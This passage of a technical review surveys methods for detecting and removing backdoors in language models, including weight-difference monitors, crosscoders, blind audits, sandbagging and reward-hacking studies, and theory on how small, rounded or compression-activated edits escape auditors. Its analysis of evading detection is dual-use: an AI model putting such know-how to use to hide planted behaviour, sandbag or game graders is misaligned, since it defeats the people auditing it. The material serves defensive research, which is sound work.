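An auditor with the base model can look for what fine-tuning added to the suspect model's internal activity. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare two matrices in each layer with their base-model versions and calculate the 20 strongest singular directions of each difference, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. While the suspect model handles ordinary traffic, a monitor records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any input that produces a similarity outside the range seen so far.

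Flagging inputs that set a new maximum or minimum along a direction doesn't require choosing a cut-off. If all the traffic comes from the same source, the latest of n inputs sets a new maximum along a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

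Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was 0.2% to 0.7%. They think the 67% result was low because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic, so the monitor had learned to accept them. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other words. It can also delete the flagged direction from the activations before they reach the next layer, which can stop the backdoor from working.

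The method detects a backdoor only when it is in use, so it can't clear a model before release unless the test traffic contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. The monitor might also track the wrong directions if the edit were below the spectral threshold. Zhong and Raghunathan did not vary the size of the edits to test this.

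Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, use activations instead of weights. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe the activations of two models on the same text as combinations of shared features. Each feature has a separate direction and strength in each model. A feature that is strong in the fine-tuned model and almost absent from the base model should represent something that fine-tuning added.

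Training a crosscoder takes tens of GPU-hours and about 100 million tokens run through both models, according to Khilar. The crosscoder can also suggest differences that don't exist. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training can shrink a feature's strength in one model to zero even though that model uses it, or describe one shared concept with different features in the two models. A crosscoder is also unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that is absent from its training text, and a particular two-token trigger has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 100 million random tokens.

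In diff interpretation tuning, the auditor asks the model to describe how it was changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a base model, each with a different favourite topic that appeared only after a secret three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these to train a LoRA adapter. When they added the adapter to one of the other 100 and asked what topic it had learned, it usually answered correctly. They repeated the experiment with models trained on news stories, which had to give the headline their stories shared.

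| Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

A language model judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The topic adapter scored almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was absent from its training data, so it had not simply learned to recognise the codes. But each adapter was useless for the other kind of behaviour, so the auditor must already know roughly what to ask about. Every test model had a behaviour to find, so the scores do not show what the adapters would report about a clean model.

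Goel and colleagues trained a version of their adapter to name the three-digit trigger code, but it was right for none of the 100 test models on any of five base models. They suggest that a network can recognise a trigger without containing it in a form that anyone can read out, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy. Khilar recovered trigger words from the weights, so some backdoors do leave a readable trace. Blind testing would have worked better for the three-digit codes, because an auditor who knew the format could have tried all 1,000.

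### Blind audits of planted behaviour

Unlike the auditor in a blind audit, the designers of these methods usually knew what they had planted. In October 2026, *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* reported an audit of a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. The auditor examined this model and a clean one in ten runs each.

| Evidence | Backdoored model | Clean model |
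|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports a hidden policy | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| Auditor names the multi-agent setting as the trigger | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

The plain verdict was barely better than guessing, with error rates that add up to 0.9. An auditor told to look for hidden behaviour evidently finds something suspicious in almost any model. The named trigger was far more informative, but scoring it requires already knowing the real one. The researchers suggest giving the model the same task in different settings and comparing the results, but the auditor would have to guess which settings matter. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it cannot establish error rates for other models.

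A public contest was closer to a real audit. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released a smaller warm-up model and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the complete weights and could also query the models and their activations online, as zxsimon describes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. According to the official results, which tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

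*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's account, shows how the weights helped. In the warm-up model, one singular direction dominated the difference from the base model's weights. When the entrant multiplied that difference by about five, the model began to recite the digits of the golden ratio without any trigger. Knowing the output, the entrant made a few guesses about mathematics and found that prompts about pi also produced it. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired at any mention of the number.

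For the large models, the same entrant spent about a month working with prompts and activations without success. On the last day, they compared the weights with those of DeepSeek-V3 and found that the strongest directions in three early layers of the first model responded to tokens containing "O" and full stops. They got the idea of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, from another language model, and prompts containing small grids produced the hidden behaviour. The comparison did not solve the other two models.

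Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, so the contest could not measure how often they would wrongly report one in a clean model. At least one solution was mistaken, however. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports solving all three large models, but the official results contradict this.

Two earlier exercises also had mixed results. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four teams at Anthropic discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Those three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one internal team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*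 (2025) cautions that success is weak evidence once the researchers know which models are which.

Even a planted behaviour may not appear reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection for testing auditors. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a small part of the suspect model to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. An auditor who failed on the other six might have had little hidden behaviour to find.

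### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner could try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers have a suitable structure. The defence uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on backdoors that no feasible test can detect.

One result concerns functions that take a list of bits and answer +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities. A parity is +1 if the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is even and −1 if it is odd. Its weight is the average of its product with the function. If a backdoor changes a share ε of the function's answers, each weight changes by at most 2ε. For example, if the backdoor changes 1% of the answers, a weight of 0.30 stays between 0.28 and 0.32.

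If a few large weights account for nearly all of the correct function, the owner can estimate them by querying the supplied model, build a new function from them, and discard the model. The backdoor's rare exceptions barely affect the new function. Like the polynomial correction method from Vafa's lecture, this method depends on knowing the structure of the correct answers, so it does not extend to ordinary language tasks.

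Owners of language models have mostly tried fine-tuning instead. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and teaches the model to respond to them safely. If the model learns to respond safely to prompts that resemble the trigger, but not to the trigger itself, fewer inputs activate the backdoor and the auditor needs more tests to find one.

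Newer proposals target the mechanism behind a backdoor inside the network. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known backdoor and uses it to remove unknown ones, on the premise that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* removes neurons instead. Researchers can test such methods on backdoors they planted themselves by measuring the attack success rate before and after the defense is applied, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that measurement.

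## Which of the theory's assumptions about the edit fail for a real attacker?

The detection limits describe an edit by how many weights it changes and how far it moves each one. A real attacker cares about how the edit changes the model's behaviour, can choose a kind of edit that the auditor did not expect, and often cannot control what later happens to the file. Some of these differences help the attacker, and others help the auditor.

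### Size and effect

Two changes of the same size can have very different effects. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, which raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight and list between one and six for each model. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an input that is already large, which creates a huge activation that persists through all later layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A very small number of those sub-networks are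 pivotal.

In the theory, an edit adds a shift to an ordinary weight. Removing a super weight doesn't fit this assumption because it changes an outlier to zero, the most ordinary value. An auditor who has only the suspect model and looks for unusually large weights would find one fewer than the original model had.

A weight's size also doesn't show whether it is critical. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix, and nothing measurable changed. They conclude that the effect is not universal. But they chose these weights by size alone, so the second group of models may have super weights that the experiment missed.

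Khilar's experiments show the same thing for larger edits. Adding random noise to thirteen layers of eight backdoored models left the attack success rate at 1.00 in every model. Changes of the same norm, taken from a clean fine-tune, destroyed the backdoor in four of them.

An edit's size doesn't determine its effect, which mostly helps the attacker because a small edit can do harm. But super weights are of limited use for a backdoor because they affect every input, and the attacker needs an edit that changes the model's behavior only when the trigger is present.

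Size can also mislead an auditor who measures a model's features instead of its weights. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ranked a crosscoder's features by how much longer each feature's vector was in a chat model than in its base model. They then added either the top or the bottom half of the ranked features to the base model's activations and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and the chat model's. With the original method of training the crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. With another method, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer and the bottom half closed 6%. Khilar cites this result as a warning about the norms of weight differences, but the vectors describe activations, so the result applies to weights only by analogy.

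### Where the attacker can put an edit

The theory assumes that scattered edits lie at random positions. If only certain weights could produce a given behaviour, an auditor could search those and ignore the rest. Experiments suggest that an editor has plenty of choice about where to make the edit, at least among layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in the language model GPT-J by garbling the subject of a prompt and checking which layers' activations, copied from a normal run, restored the right answer. They then used ROME to change each fact at nine layers. At eight of the nine layers, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and where the fact seemed to be stored explained only another 0.1%.

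In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar result for attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They optimised edits to make a model with 1,024 heads answer more truthfully. Edits at 16 random heads often worked as well as edits at the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model.

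Being able to choose which layer to edit helps the attacker little if the auditor can test every layer. Suppose the auditor computes one normally distributed statistic for each of GPT-J's 28 layers and allows 5% false alarms overall. An edit must then shift its layer's statistic by 4.6 standard deviations for the auditor to catch it 95% of the time, compared with 3.3 if the auditor knew the layer in advance.

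Scattering an edit at random among a billion weights would hide it far better, but it is less clear that a backdoor can work when scattered this way. The closest evidence is another experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, who trained only 4,096 weights in a model with 1.3 billion. When they chose the weights at random within one type of matrix, accuracy on four-choice science questions rose from 61% to 64%. When they trained 4,096 of the largest weights instead, accuracy fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. So training scattered weights can improve a model, although this was a single run and the task was not a backdoor.

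### Is there a smallest working edit?

The detection boundary is the size an edit must reach before a test can find it, and it does not determine how large an edit a working backdoor needs. If every working backdoor required an edit well above the boundary, an auditor with enough computation could always detect one. Proving that backdoors require such large edits would take a lower bound on the size of a working edit.

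Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive such a bound for a given input. Let the margin γ be the gap between the score of the model's answer and that of the runner-up, and let L be the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. Any edit that changes the answer must have a norm of at least

γ / (√2 L).

For an edit to the final layer, L is the length of the layer's input. The smallest edit lowers one row of the matrix and raises another by the same amount. If the margin is 10 and the input has length 64, the edit's norm must be at least 10/(1.414 × 64) = 0.11, which changes each row by 0.078. If clean fine-tunes vary with a standard deviation of 0.0005, that change is 156 standard deviations. In a matrix with 50,000 rows of 4,096 weights, comparing the rows' sums of squares reliably detects changes of about 25 standard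 deviations, so the auditor would find this edit easily. But with a margin of 1, each row changes by only 16 standard deviations, and the test would usually miss the edit.

The bound depends on the input, and the attacker picks the trigger. If the model already comes close to giving the answer the attacker wants on triggered inputs, a very small edit is enough. The theorem therefore gives no minimum edit size that applies to every backdoor.

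A backdoor must also leave other inputs alone, and it can do so without a larger edit if the model's features have a high intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stealth edits to large language models* that the selectivity of an edit depends on this dimension. For example, if features pointed in random directions, about 6% of ordinary inputs would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the trigger in 10 dimensions, but only about 1 in 20 million would in 100 dimensions.

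*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who poison training data with a constant trigger, a fixed shift added to the input. It proves lower bounds on the model's errors on ordinary and triggered inputs. The bounds are highest when the shift is small enough that triggered inputs lie among ordinary ones, because the model then cannot treat the two groups differently. If ordinary inputs follow a bell curve, a successful trigger needs a length of at least order √(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million raises this minimum by only 22%. If ordinary inputs do not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily short.

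This minimum does not carry over to the weights, and the size of the trigger may even trade off against the size of the edit. In a linear classifier, adding a trigger of length ℓ changes the score by at most ℓ times the norm of the weights. To make the trigger move the score by an extra γ, the attacker must change the weights by at least γ/ℓ, so a longer trigger permits a smaller edit. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) similarly derives an upper bound on the edit an attacker needs in a neural network, and the bound is small when the trigger is strong and uses features that vary little in clean data. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports planting backdoors in image and text models while keeping every weight close to its original value.

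These results show that small edits can work, but the auditor needs a proof that edits below some size never do. Such a proof is sometimes possible for an individual network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool for networks that store their weights as low-precision integers. The tool either proves that bit-flip attacks of a given strength cannot succeed or identifies the vulnerable weights. None of these works gives a general minimum edit size for language models, so the detection boundary cannot guarantee that working backdoors are detectable.

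### Attackers who know the test

An auditor who publishes a test, or uses the same one for years, gives attackers time to look for edits it misses. A lower bound on the error rates still holds against such attackers, but a measured detection rate may not.

To prove a lower bound, statisticians choose a class of edits C and a way of drawing from it at random, such as 4,000 shifts of 1.1 noise standard deviations at random positions. They then show that every test struggles to tell the edited models from clean ones. Let A be the set of all edits the attacker could make. If A includes C, then for any test,

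false alarm rate + worst miss rate over A ≥ false alarm rate + worst miss rate over C ≥ 1 − TV.

With the 4,000 shifts, the right-hand side is at least 0.90. Giving the attacker more options cannot lower the worst miss rate, so the bound still holds. The attacker doesn't need to know the test, because the same random draw works against every test. Keeping the test secret or choosing it at random can help an auditor against attackers who exploit the weaknesses of one test, but it cannot push the worst miss rate below this bound.

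A detection rate, by contrast, describes only the edits in the evaluation. Khilar's method, for example, failed once the attacker trained against its score, although the evidence was still in the weights. In all eight models trained this way, a trigger token ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned. But the method ranks tokens by their highest score across all those places, and the trigger token did not come first in that combined ranking. The auditor could instead report the top token from every place, but that would produce more false candidates, and the attacker could train against the new rule too.

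The lower bound holds only if A includes C. If no working backdoor consists of faint shifts at random positions, the attacker cannot use the edits the bound depends on. The limits for block or low-rank edits, which are often lower, may then be more relevant. A detection guarantee, by contrast, still holds if the attacker has fewer options than the proof allowed, but it can fail if the attacker has more. Comparing the file with an exact trusted copy avoids this problem because it detects every change.

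### Rounding and later changes to the weights

In the theory, weights are real numbers and a shift can be as small as the attacker likes. Stored weights can take only certain values. One simple rounding method, which Yu and colleagues describe, divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps of

(max − min) / (2^(N−1) − 1),

where N is the number of bits. If a matrix's weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, the step is 0.2/127 = 0.0016 for 8 bits and 0.2/7 = 0.029 for 4 bits. The shift of 0.001 from the earlier example is smaller than either. After rounding, some of the shifted weights have the value they would have had without the edit, and the rest are one whole step away from it. For 4,000 such shifts, the expected results are:

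| Format | Rounding step | Edits that survive | Size of each surviving edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, for weights near 0.02 | 0.00012 | 4,000 | about 0.001 |
| 8 bits | 0.0016 | about 2,540 | 0.0016 |
| 8 bits, with one weight of 1.2 in each matrix | 0.010 | about 390 | 0.010 |
| 4 bits | 0.029 | about 140 | 0.029 |

The last three rows assume that the original weights fall evenly between the rounding points. The third row shows how much a single outlier can change the result.

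Rounding can easily erase a small edit to one weight, but the combined effect of many edits may survive. With 4 bits, 140 of the original 4,000 shifts remain, and they add up to about 4.0, the same total as before rounding. If all the edits push one output equally in the same direction, rounding them typically changes their total effect by only about 8%, although rounding the other weights adds more error.

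Rounding also hides evidence from an auditor who relies on clean fine-tunes. With 4-bit weights, ordinary training variation of 0.0005 would move about 14 million out of a billion weights to a neighbouring value. That number would vary by about 3,700 by chance, so the auditor would not notice if the attacker's edit moved another 140. If the attacker instead edits a file that is already rounded, the smallest possible change is a full rounding step, and an auditor with the exact rounded original would find it immediately.

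Evans and Tanner demonstrate backdoors that stay dormant in the full-precision model and become active after low-rank compression, which discards a matrix's smaller singular values. An auditor who runs only the full-precision model would see normal behaviour. Evans and Tanner's formulas also give a condition that rules out such activation. If the largest singular value discarded from the final layer is s, compression can change the margin for an input of length 64 by at most √2 × 64 × s. For s = 0.05 this is about 4.5, so this kind of compression cannot change an answer with a larger margin.

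Later training and merging can shrink an edit relative to the noise around it. Suppose an edit starts at 2.0 noise standard deviations. Averaging the tampered model with a clean fine-tune of the same base halves the edit but shrinks independent noise only by a factor of √2, which leaves the edit at 1.4 standard deviations. A second round of clean fine-tuning, with as much independent noise as the first, keeps the edit the same size but increases the noise by a factor of √2, so the ratio is again 1.4. For 4,000 edits among a billion weights, either change raises the lowest possible sum of error rates from about 0.6 to at least 0.83.

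Merging also halves the edit, which may stop the backdoor from working, whereas further fine-tuning can make the edit harder to detect without making it smaller. Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend on the model. Khilar retrained only the early layers, which the poisoning had left unchanged, on clean data. All 20 GPT-2 models kept their backdoors, but one Qwen model lost its backdoor entirely. Tanveer's edited Phi-2 still produced its marker after pruning at a 1% setting, but Tanveer cautions that survival through fine-tuning, merging or conversion must be tested for each model.
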